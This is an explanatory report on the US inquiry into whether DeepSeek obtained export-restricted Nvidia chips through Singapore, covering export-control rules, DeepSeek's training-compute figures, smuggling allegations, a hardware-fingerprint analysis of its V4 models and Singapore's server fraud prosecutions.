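# The US inquiry into whether DeepSeek obtained restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore

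## What did US officials investigate, and why did suspicion fall on Singapore?

In late January 2025, news organisations reported that US officials were examining whether DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, had obtained Nvidia chips that US rules barred from China. The officials were also examining whether companies in Singapore had bought the chips and passed them on.

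Nvidia, an American company, designs the processors that most developers of large AI models use. Since 2022, US export controls have limited which of these processors may go to China. Export controls forbid sending certain goods to certain countries or users without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

The set of restricted chips changed between 2022 and 2025, and much of the argument about DeepSeek depends on the dates. In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export the A100 and the H100, then Nvidia's strongest data-centre chips. Nvidia then made the H800 for China, within the new limits. US officials banned the H800 in October 2023, according to *US probing if DeepSeek got Nvidia chips from firms in Singapore*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore, and Nvidia designed a still weaker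 chip, the H20. The H20 could still go to China in January 2025. The US government did not tell Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 until 9 April, as Nvidia (2025) disclosed in its results for that quarter. The owner of an H800 in a Chinese data centre could therefore have bought it lawfully before October 2023, so the chip alone is not a sign of smuggling, though an H100 would be much harder to explain.

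In the week of 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering and that in some respects performed as well as comparable American systems. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% to $118.58, BusinessWorld reported, a loss of about $600 billion in market value (Kahn, 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). Investors feared that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI and others with far fewer Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's researchers had written that they trained V3, a model released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. If that account was complete, the company had achieved a great deal with chips that the United States had once allowed it to buy. US officials were reportedly looking into whether DeepSeek had more or better chips than it acknowledged.

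### The reports of 30 and 31 January 2025

Bloomberg reported on the evening of 30 January 2025 in Washington (31 January UTC) that White House and FBI officials were trying to determine whether DeepSeek had used intermediaries in Singapore to buy chips that the US had banned from sale to China (*US Probing If DeepSeek Got Nvidia Chips From Firms in Singapore*, 2025). Its sources were people "familiar with the matter", who asked for anonymity because the conversations were private. The FBI declined to comment, and the White House and DeepSeek did not immediately reply.

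On 31 January, Reuters cited a single unnamed person as saying that the Commerce Department was looking into whether DeepSeek had been using US chips that may not go to China. RTÉ ran the story as *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips*. The same person said that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China out of countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but did not say that DeepSeek's own chips had come by any of those routes. Reuters could not determine whether the company had used restricted chips. Li (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, says that Bloomberg then reported the Commerce Department's inquiry from its own sources, so the evidence for that inquiry may come from more than one person.

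Neither agency reported a charge or a subpoena, or said when the inquiry had begun. The two stories show only that people with some knowledge of the government's work said officials were asking whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore.

Howard Lutnick had already gone much further in public. He was President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, who oversees BIS. On 29 January, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that DeepSeek had "bought tons of" Nvidia's chips and "found their ways around it", according to Rev's transcript, *Howard Lutnick Confirmation Hearing*. He later compared export controls without tariffs behind them to a game of whack-a-mole, in which China finds a way around each new barrier, and added, "I do not believe that DeepSeek was done all above board".

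Lutnick offered no evidence, and it is unclear exactly what he was alleging. A company could have "bought tons of" H800s legally in 2023. In the same answers he complained that DeepSeek had relied on Meta's openly available models and had taken American intellectual property. When Senator John Curtis doubted that the Chinese model was cheaper and better, Lutnick replied that "it's easy to be cheaper if you steal it", according to the transcript published by Curtis's office. Copying a model and smuggling a chip are separate accusations, and evidence for one would do little to prove the other. Lutnick was also still a nominee to head the department, so his remarks show what he believed rather than anything BIS had found.

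On the same day, the leaders of the House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, sent a letter to Mike Waltz, the national security adviser. They asked him to consider controls on the H20 and to strengthen the rules on shipments through third countries with a high risk of diversion (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a destination or user other than the declared one. They gave Singapore as an example and wrote that such countries should face "strict licensing requirements" unless they showed "a willingness to crack down" on goods passing through their territory to China.

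The letter said that DeepSeek had made extensive use of the H20 and the H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall outside the export controls then in force, and criticized Washington for updating its rules too slowly. It did not accuse DeepSeek of smuggling. The only evidence it cited about Singapore was that the country accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the company's most recent quarter.

### Why Singapore

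That number had been circulating for days. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions* describes how people online, excited by a claim that DeepSeek had a stockpile of H100s, took the Singapore share as a sign of how the chips might have reached the company. The site asked Nvidia about it on Sunday 26 January, four days before Bloomberg's report.

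Suspicion also grew because Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue had risen from 9% to 22% in two years, as The Diplomat noted in *Is China’s DeepSeek Using Smuggled AI Chips From Singapore?*. In the quarter that ended on 27 October 2024, customers in Singapore accounted for $7.7 billion, according to Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. That was nearly three times the $2.7 billion of a year earlier, while Nvidia's total revenue had nearly doubled. It was also more than the $5.4 billion from China and Hong Kong together.

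Reports of smuggling gave better grounds for suspicion than the revenue line. In August 2024, according to The Diplomat, the technology publication The Information reported that networks of smugglers were using shell companies and sham data centres to get Nvidia's best chips to Chinese buyers. That December, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to find out how its products had kept turning up in China.

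The chip controls had also left Singapore relatively open. In 2023 the Biden administration extended them to more than 40 countries that might serve as way stations to China, but not to Singapore, according to the Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. An intermediary there could attract less scrutiny than one in most of the Middle East. The outgoing administration published a further rule on 13 January 2025, after DeepSeek had trained V3. It provided for licences on large shipments to Singapore and most other countries, but shipments of fewer than about 1,700 processors would need only a notification.

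### Billed to Singapore, delivered elsewhere

Nvidia first responded publicly on 27 January, before the reports of an inquiry. It said DeepSeek's work showed how developers could create new models with "compute that is fully export control compliant", as quoted by The Edge Malaysia in *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips* (2025). Bloomberg took this to mean that Nvidia believed DeepSeek had broken no US rules. The statement is a seller's opinion about a customer, issued on the day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and Nvidia did not explain how it knew.

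Two days later a spokesperson said the revenue associated with Singapore "does not indicate diversion to China", according to The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs and Singapore laws* (2025). This argument depends on the fact that Nvidia sorts its revenue by billing location, the country of the customer that receives the invoice, which may not be where the goods go. For example, if an American cloud company orders chips for a data centre in Texas through a subsidiary in Singapore, the whole sale counts as Singapore revenue even though the chips never go there. Before anyone asked about DeepSeek, Nvidia had already stated in the filing that most shipments associated with Singapore revenue went to other places and that shipments to Singapore "were insignificant".

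Singapore's government at first added little to Nvidia's account and did not independently corroborate it. On 1 February, the Ministry of Trade and Industry repeated the 22% figure and the filing's caveat in its *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025), then cited Nvidia's explanation that many customers buy through Singapore for use in the West. On DeepSeek itself, the ministry wrote that Nvidia "has also stated that there is no reason to believe" the company obtained export-controlled products from Singapore. Speaking for itself, the ministry said only that it expected American companies to obey US controls and Singapore's laws, and that its customs and law enforcement agencies would continue working with their US counterparts. Reuters noted, in an updated story that The Standard published as *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted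 AI chips source says*, that the ministry had not confirmed whether DeepSeek got restricted chips through Singapore.

By 18 February, Singapore's government had made some checks of its own. Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that goods physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, and that major enterprises and the Singapore government were using most of them, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025).

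The two percentages do describe the same three months. Tan spoke of "the third quarter of 2024", which might suggest July to September, but he gave 22% as the billing share for that quarter, which matches Nvidia's quarter to 27 October, and Heijmans (2025), reporting for Bloomberg, also gives the period as the three months ending in October. With Nvidia's total for the quarter, $35,082 million, both shares convert into dollars:

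| Quarter to 27 October 2024 | Share of Nvidia's revenue | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Billed to Singapore | 21.9% | $7,697 million |
| Physically delivered to Singapore | under 1% | under $351 million |
| Billed to Singapore, delivered elsewhere | at least 20.9% | at least $7,346 million |

More than 95% of what Nvidia billed to Singapore therefore went to other countries. The lawmakers treated this gap between billing and delivery as a warning sign, but central purchasing by multinational companies would produce the same gap. The 22% figure does not measure diversion, because the filing does not list the countries where the goods ended up. Even a delivery to China would not necessarily have been unlawful, since Chinese companies could still buy the H20.

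The billing explanation does not rule out smuggling through Singapore either, because general statements about "most shipments" and "many customers" could be true even if a small share of the chips were smuggled. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those chips would cost about $61 million, or 0.8% of what Nvidia billed to Singapore in that quarter.

Chips diverted through Singapore could also be missing entirely from the Singapore line of Nvidia's revenue table, a problem that neither side of the argument made much of in early 2025. The table sorts sales by direct customer, and according to the filing these customers include the manufacturers that build Nvidia's chips into servers, the computers that data centres install. If a Singapore company buys servers from one of those manufacturers, Nvidia's customer is the manufacturer, and the sale may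 appear under the United States or Taiwan. Tan did not say whether his figure for physical deliveries included chips that arrived inside other companies' servers.

A server's first delivery address does not show where it ends up. Within weeks, the Singapore authorities were investigating servers that had gone on from Singapore to Malaysia, and K. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, said they did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination, as Fortune reported in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

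Singapore had less legal power to act on such cases than the American lawmakers' letter might suggest. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act implements export controls agreed by groups of countries, whereas the US chip rules are unilateral. Tan told parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce the US rules, though it expected companies to take account of any foreign rules that applied to their business. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, said the government would not countenance "evasion, deception, false declarations or even mis-accounting", in an exchange that Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry published as *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). On that view, a company in Singapore could be prosecuted there for lying to its supplier about where servers were going.

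## What is the evidence that DeepSeek used restricted chips?

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek trained V3, the model from which it developed R1, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI work, running for one hour. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it, took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and final adjustments took 5,000.

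Dividing the total by the number of chips gives the length of the whole run:

2,788,000 GPU-hours ÷ 2,048 GPUs ≈ 1,361 hours, or about 57 days

Pre-training alone works out at 54 days, in line with the researchers' statement that it took less than two months.

The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2. Buying the cluster instead of renting it would have cost about $61 million, eleven times as much. The report says the figure leaves out earlier research and trial experiments with the model's design, algorithms and data. Its cost table also has no line for training the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason during the final adjustments. DeepSeek may therefore have needed far more computing power than the headline figure suggests, and may have owned many more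 than 2,048 chips, without having misreported anything.

Outsiders can test whether the reported hours are plausible for a model of this size. By a common estimate, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* uses this method to estimate that V3 needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips. The scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

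These checks make it unlikely that DeepSeek greatly understated the size of the final run. But they depend on DeepSeek's own description of its training data, which nobody can confirm from the published model. They would also produce much the same result if DeepSeek had used H100s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (May 2025), by DeepSeek's researchers, gives the same number of H800s, but it repeats the earlier account rather than confirming it. The V3 figures also exclude the further training that turned V3 into R1.

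### Four ways to obtain the computing power

A Chinese company could have obtained this much computing power in four ways, and US law treats them differently.

DeepSeek could have bought chips such as the A100 and H800 before the United States restricted them, then lawfully kept using them. Its co-founder Liang Wenfeng has said the company owns 10,000 A100s, according to Sherwood News.

A company could also buy the chips Nvidia was still allowed to sell, which in January 2025 meant the H20. In 2026 the US government loosened its restrictions on the stronger H200 in return for 25% of the sales, although the conditions have complicated approvals, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

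Diverting restricted chips to China is the plainly unlawful way DeepSeek could have gained access to them. Proof that DeepSeek used such chips would not by itself show who moved them or how much DeepSeek knew.

Finally, a company can rent chips that stay in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, while engineers in China log in over the internet. US export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", the investor Stephen Wu told AFP in the article that China Money Network carried, which is broadly right but leaves out some limits on users. The 2026 rule on the H200 also forbids licensees to give remote access to prohibited users such as the Chinese military, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). The controls on Nvidia's newest chips cover exports to Chinese firms as well as to China, according to Sizov's Ukrainian article *Banned Nvidia Chips Are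 Behind China's Most Powerful AI Models* (2026). A Malaysian company that rents its chips to a Chinese customer may therefore be within the rules, while selling the same chips to a Chinese company's own data centre next door would need a licence.

Investigators cannot tell from a model's quality which of these routes its developer took. An H800 does the same arithmetic whether a company bought it in Hangzhou in 2023, smuggled it into China a year later or rented it in Johor, so V3 would have come out the same in each case. Good performance is also not proof that a developer had better chips than it admits, because the developer could have run weaker chips for longer or found ways to need less computation. In a January 2025 opinion piece quoted by Fortune (2025), Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued that the restrictions had driven Chinese companies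 to become more efficient. This is compatible with smuggling, since a company short of chips has reason both to economise and to look for more. To tell the routes apart, investigators would need purchase records, evidence from the data centres or some physical trace of the hardware in the model.

### The allegations of 2025

In the week of R1's release, a claim circulated that DeepSeek had a secret stockpile of H100s. Sherwood News noted at the time that smugglers had reportedly brought H100s into China, but that there was no evidence DeepSeek had done so. Liang acknowledged 10,000 A100s, nearly five times the number of chips in the V3 cluster, so a large stock would not have been suspicious in itself. The type of chip and the date of purchase were what mattered. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied with the controls.

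Chinese buyers who were willing to break the rules could get H100s. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told the House science committee in written testimony in 2025 that journalists at The Information had interviewed people in eight separate smuggling networks in mid-2024, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. This makes the accusation against DeepSeek credible, but it would also make the same accusation credible against any other large Chinese developer.

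On 16 April 2025 the House select committee published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee formally alleged that DeepSeek had bypassed the controls by using restricted Nvidia chips from third parties based in Singapore, according to *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*, a client note by the law firm WilmerHale. Nvidia had already rejected the idea in the statement that Singapore's trade ministry cited in February. Shanmugam, Singapore's law minister, called the server prosecutions there "unrelated" to the DeepSeek allegations, though WilmerHale notes that some news media had reported a possible connection.

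It is unclear which chips the committee meant. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, later summarised the finding in a letter, writing that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China". That description fits both smuggled H100s and H800s that DeepSeek bought legally before the ban. In the same letter, Moolenaar called the H800s behind V3 "export-controlled chips" without alleging that anyone had smuggled them. Neither his summary nor WilmerHale's specifies a supplier, shipment or quantity.

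The next major allegation was far more specific. On 10 December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. It cited six unnamed people, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. Blackwell followed the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. Blackwell chips had never been legal to ship to China without a licence, so DeepSeek could not explain them as old stock.

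Those people described a method that would get past an ordinary inspection. Suppliers first shipped the servers legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then took the servers apart, moved the parts through customs under false pretences and rebuilt the systems in China. They reportedly preferred smaller servers with eight chips each. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) noted that the countries were not named.

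DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. Nvidia told The Information that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network. A spokesperson said the company had seen no substantiation of, and received no tips about, "phantom datacenters" built to deceive it and then dismantled, according to Asianet Newsable, which cited CNBC. Nvidia said only that it had no evidence, although headlines called this a denial. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because the servers in such a scheme would pass inspection before they disappeared. Smugglers have also fooled inspectors who came later by copying the serial numbers of Supermicro servers already in China and attaching them to other machines, according to another investigation by The Information that Allen quoted.

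In early December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the US Senate that smugglers were getting the company's AI chips into China (Euronews, *Are Nvidia's AI chips reaching China despite US export bans, and how?*, 2026). His testimony makes the December 2025 account harder to dismiss as far-fetched, but the part about DeepSeek still rests on six people whose names and documents are not public.

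### Nvidia's help with the H800s

Moolenaar's letter of 28 January 2026 to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick returned to the older chips, the H800s. Citing records that the committee had obtained from Nvidia, Moolenaar argued that Nvidia's engineers had given DeepSeek "extensive technical support" that helped it get near-frontier performance out of these chips. Nvidia had also proposed to package DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for its own business customers. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that Moolenaar complained that the Chinese military went on to use the resulting models.

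In the letter, Moolenaar did not allege that this help was illegal. He wrote that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist at the time and that Nvidia had treated it as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support". He also quoted Nvidia's explanation that it worked with DeepSeek to promote the wider use of AI and to improve its products.

The letter, if anything, supports DeepSeek's account of which chips it used. If Nvidia's engineers were helping DeepSeek tune its software for H800s, then DeepSeek was training on H800s, and its efficiency can be explained without hidden H100s. But the letter's quotations may not be independent evidence. Moolenaar quoted Nvidia's internal reporting as "boasting" that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, and attributed the gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Both phrases appear word for word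 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which has been public since December 2024. Nvidia's staff may simply have copied DeepSeek's published claims into their own reports. If so, the quotations don't independently confirm the number of hours, and the "co-design" may be DeepSeek's description of its own work. The full records might show what Nvidia's engineers did and which machines they saw.

### The chips behind V4

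Less than a month later, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official said that the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia and that the US government expected the company to remove technical signs of American hardware before releasing the model. If the chips are there, DeepSeek cannot have been renting them abroad, and sending them there would have required a US licence. But The Decoder reported that the official spoke anonymously and would not say how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond.

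DeepSeek released two versions of its V4 model, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, in April 2026. On 12 November, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit Unemployment Labs, published the first detailed technical evidence about the chips DeepSeek used for them.

DePue's method relies on training not completely erasing the numbers a model starts with. Before training, a developer fills the model with random-looking numbers that a program generates from a starting value called a seed. The numbers also depend on the layout of the chip that runs the program, including how many processor cores it has. DePue recovered faint traces of these numbers from the trained models that the companies had published, then searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for one that reproduced them.

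The patterns in V4-Flash matched Nvidia's B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and those in V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which have 152. All four are Blackwell chips. In a search that large, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. For the six Chinese models in which DePue found Blackwell patterns, the strongest matches were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For V4-Flash, DePue reproduced the match on a physical Blackwell chip and ruled out the only known alternative, a specially configured AMD chip that also needs a licence for export to China.

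This is strong evidence that DeepSeek had Blackwells when it started work on these models. It is a natural inference that DeepSeek also trained them on Blackwells, since a developer has little reason to set up a model on one type of chip and train it on another. On that assumption, Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek used 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells for V4-Flash and 2,000 to 2,500 for V4-Pro. The margins are wide, from 750 to 6,000 for V4-Pro. The group assumes a price of $70,000 per chip, which puts the V4-Pro hardware at $140 million to $175 million on the central estimate.

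The fingerprint cannot show where the chips were, so it cannot establish a breach of the controls. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the same 152-core fingerprint as V4-Pro, but the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had gained access to its high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network. DeepSeek's Blackwells could likewise have been in a foreign data centre, and the case for Inner Mongolia still depends on the anonymous official. The fingerprints also only partly fit the smuggling story of December 2025. The B200 and B300 are commonly sold in eight-chip servers of the kind the dealers reportedly preferred, but Nvidia sells the GB200 and GB300 mainly in racks of 72 chips, which would be much harder to take apart and move unnoticed.

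The method is of little use for V3, the model that started the inquiry. V3 has a Hopper fingerprint, which matches DeepSeek's account and rules out Blackwell, but the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same fingerprint. DePue's table lists V3's chip as an H800 based only on DeepSeek's statement.

### Which claims involve Singapore

Of these allegations, only the House committee's April 2025 report named Singapore as part of DeepSeek's supply chain, as the officials in Bloomberg's first story had suspected. The sources for the December 2025 report referred to Southeast Asia. The official who said Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia did not say how they got there, and Moolenaar's January 2026 letter does not mention Singapore. According to China Money Network, US authorities suspect a Singapore-based company of smuggling AI chips into China, but the article does not connect those chips with DeepSeek.

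The best published evidence is for the claim that DeepSeek used Blackwells for V4, because other researchers can repeat DePue's analysis on the same public files. The claims that smugglers supplied those chips and that the chips are in China come from anonymous sources. For V3 and R1, the models that prompted the inquiry, the public technical evidence is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s, but cannot rule out H100s or show when and where DeepSeek got its chips.

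## What do the Singapore server cases allege?

By mid-November 2026, Singapore police had charged five people and six companies in cases involving servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. They accuse eight of the defendants of lying to Dell, Supermicro or Asus to obtain servers, and the other three of offences over the later purchase of some of those servers. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

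### How the alleged scheme worked

Most of the fraud charges concern the Aperia group, which consists of three Singapore companies. According to police, one of these companies would order servers from a manufacturer and say that it would be the end user, the company that would use the machines, although it did not intend to be. The manufacturer would sell the servers on that understanding. Manufacturers want to know who the end user is because US export controls may forbid them to supply certain users.

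On 3 March 2025, four days after the first charges, K Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, said Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which had then sent them to Malaysia. He said there was "some basis" for assuming that they had then gone somewhere else, but that he did not want to speculate, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). He did not know how many servers there were.

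The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) restates that Singapore does not enforce the US export controls. Its courts will therefore not decide whether anyone broke the US chip rules. Prosecutors rely on section 424B of the Penal Code, which covers fraud by false representation and carries up to 20 years in prison. Shanmugam explained fraud as making false statements to induce someone to do something they otherwise would not have done. On this theory, the victim is the manufacturer, which might not have sold the servers if it had known who would get them.

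Prosecutors can win such a case without tracing any chips to China. Suppose a company tells Dell that it will use 50 servers itself when it has already agreed to sell them to a firm across the street. The statement is false even if the servers never leave Singapore, and prosecutors would then have to prove only that the company made it dishonestly. A conviction would therefore show that the defendants deceived a supplier, but it might leave the servers' final destination as uncertain as it is now.

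In March 2025 Shanmugam also suggested that Singapore's agencies might be victims, because customs documents may have misstated where the servers were going. Singapore Customs was then looking for possible offences under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act. None of the charges that police had described by July 2026 were brought under either law. They all concern statements to suppliers, the handling of money or the running of companies.

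### From three defendants to eight

On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, seized records and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Police were investigating 22 individuals and companies. The next day they charged three men: Alan Wei Zhaolun, the chief executive of Aperia International; Aaron Woon Guo Jie, its head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national who police later said controlled another company, Luxuriate Your Life.

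Prosecutors added charges against Wei and Woon on 6 March, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore adds charges for duo held in server fraud case* (2025). Each man now faced one count of conspiring to defraud Supermicro and one relating to Dell. The Exchange Asia's *Three Men Facing Nvidia Chip Fraud Charges Receive Additional Charges* reported that they had allegedly promised in 2024 that the goods would not go to anyone unauthorised, and that Li also faced new charges.

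More than a year later, on 2 April 2026, police charged a fourth person, Aperia International's chief financial officer Jenny Lim, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to deceive Dell's Singapore branch between November 2023 and February 2025 (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026).

Police expanded the case in July, adding Asus to the list of allegedly deceived suppliers, bringing money-laundering charges and prosecuting companies for the first time. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Wei, Woon and Lim each face eight fraud charges covering November 2023 to February 2025. The three Aperia companies face a total of eight because police attribute the officers' statements to the companies they represented.

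Police allege that on two occasions in November 2023 Li falsely told Supermicro that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would keep the servers and rent them out. He also faces one charge each of fraudulent trading, helping somebody gain unauthorised access to another company's bank account, and abetting a director's failure to exercise reasonable diligence.

The money-laundering charges indicate roughly how much the Aperia officers allegedly made. Police allege that about S$1 million of the proceeds reached Woon's personal account and another S$1 million reached Lim's. They also allege that Wei received S$3.2 million in his accounts and put S$38 million towards a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million). If none of this money is counted twice, the alleged proceeds total about S$43 million. Wei bought the house between July and October 2024, according to *Nvidia chips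 case*, a Straits Times court report (Alkhatib, 2026). Police have barred its sale and seized roughly S$1 million from bank accounts. The S$56 million total in the police headline is therefore mostly the value of the house, which police allege Wei bought only partly with criminal proceeds.

### Shi Bingzhe and the 917 servers

On 13 November 2026 police charged Shi Bingzhe, a 34-year-old Chinese national, and two companies in which he held senior posts, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. News organisations described the charges against him differently. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported that he faced 41 charges "for consenting to the commission of fraud by false representation", but also called them money-laundering charges. Tan's early Straits Times story, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026), dated the charges to 12 November and reported that they included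 one for acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct. The Star's *Singapore court hands Chinese national 41 charges* (2026) reported that all 41 were for that offence. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reported that Shi had allegedly consented to money laundering by the two companies.

CNA's description fits the police account best. According to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026), police allege that Superphi and NJ Global obtained 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. The companies allegedly had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the benefits of fraud. Shi was Superphi's director and NJ Global's chief operating officer. Police accuse him of consenting, as a key officer, to the companies' offences, not of lying to Dell, Supermicro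 or Asus.

The number of charges and the maximum sentences support this reading. Superphi faces six charges and NJ Global 35, one for each transaction, and the total matches Shi's 41. Each of Shi's charges carries up to ten years in prison, the maximum for money laundering, whereas fraud by false representation carries up to 20. The confusion may come from the title of the Singapore Police Force's release, *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026), which goes on to name the fraud against the suppliers rather than Shi's own alleged offence.

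| Defendant | Position at the time | Charges by 13 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia group | 8 fraud, 3 money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia group | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia group | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering |
| Aperia International | Company | 5 fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Company | 2 fraud |
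| A-Speed Infotech | Company | 1 fraud |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 fraud, 1 fraudulent trading, 2 other |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Company | 2 fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director, Superphi; chief operating officer, NJ Global | 41 money laundering |
| Superphi | Company | 6 money laundering |
| NJ Global Financial | Company | 35 money laundering |

The November charges matter for the earlier ones because they identify buyers. If Aperia International sold 917 servers to two other companies, it will have trouble maintaining that it was their end user. An acquittal of the Aperia defendants would probably undermine the case against Shi, because the servers can be the benefits of Aperia's fraud only if there was a fraud. Police have not publicly traced these servers beyond Superphi and NJ Global.

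### Pleas and defences

Lawyers at WongPartnership representing Wei and the three Aperia companies said on 6 July 2026 that their clients would contest every charge. According to Alkhatib's report, the lawyers asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux" and said the deals were commercial transactions with suppliers and customers in the United States and elsewhere that had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions.

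Those rules were changing when the alleged deception began in November 2023, a month after the United States tightened its chip controls. But new rules would not by themselves explain why a buyer named the wrong end user. The argument may be more useful against the allegation of dishonesty. A company that owns servers and rents out their computing power might honestly call itself the end user, while a supplier might reserve the term for the customer who runs programs on them. The lawyers have not publicly drawn this distinction, and it would help only with servers that the Aperia companies kept.

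Wei, Woon, Lim and Li had not entered pleas by 1 July, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money laundering charges* (2026), a report carried by ChinaTechNews. The court scheduled pre-trial conferences for Wei and the Aperia companies on 14 August. The cases against all four people were still pending on 13 November, according to Boult's *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (2026), written for the identity-verification company Sumsub. Shi, Superphi and NJ Global are due back in court on 4 January 2027. News reports up to mid-November gave no trial date for any defendant.

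### Did the servers go to DeepSeek?

Channel NewsAsia (CNA), a Singapore broadcaster, reported a link between the server case and DeepSeek. Other outlets have implied one through the order of events. Tan, for instance, correctly wrote that the case came to light after the US investigation into DeepSeek. The government denies that the US investigation prompted its own. Shanmugam said police had acted on an anonymous tip-off that did not come from any country, and that the US had made no request.

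At the same press conference, Shanmugam called the case "unrelated" to speculation about the circumvention of US controls on Nvidia chips, saying that Singapore had started the investigation independently and had found possible breaches of its own laws. Those reasons don't address who received the servers, so his remark doesn't rule out a link to smuggling. He also said officials had assessed that the servers might contain Nvidia chips and items subject to US export controls.

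A Bloomberg reporter then asked Shanmugam whether any of the chips had gone to China, and to DeepSeek in particular. He replied that he would be happy to share such information "at an appropriate time" if the government had it, but that it knew only that the servers had gone to Malaysia.

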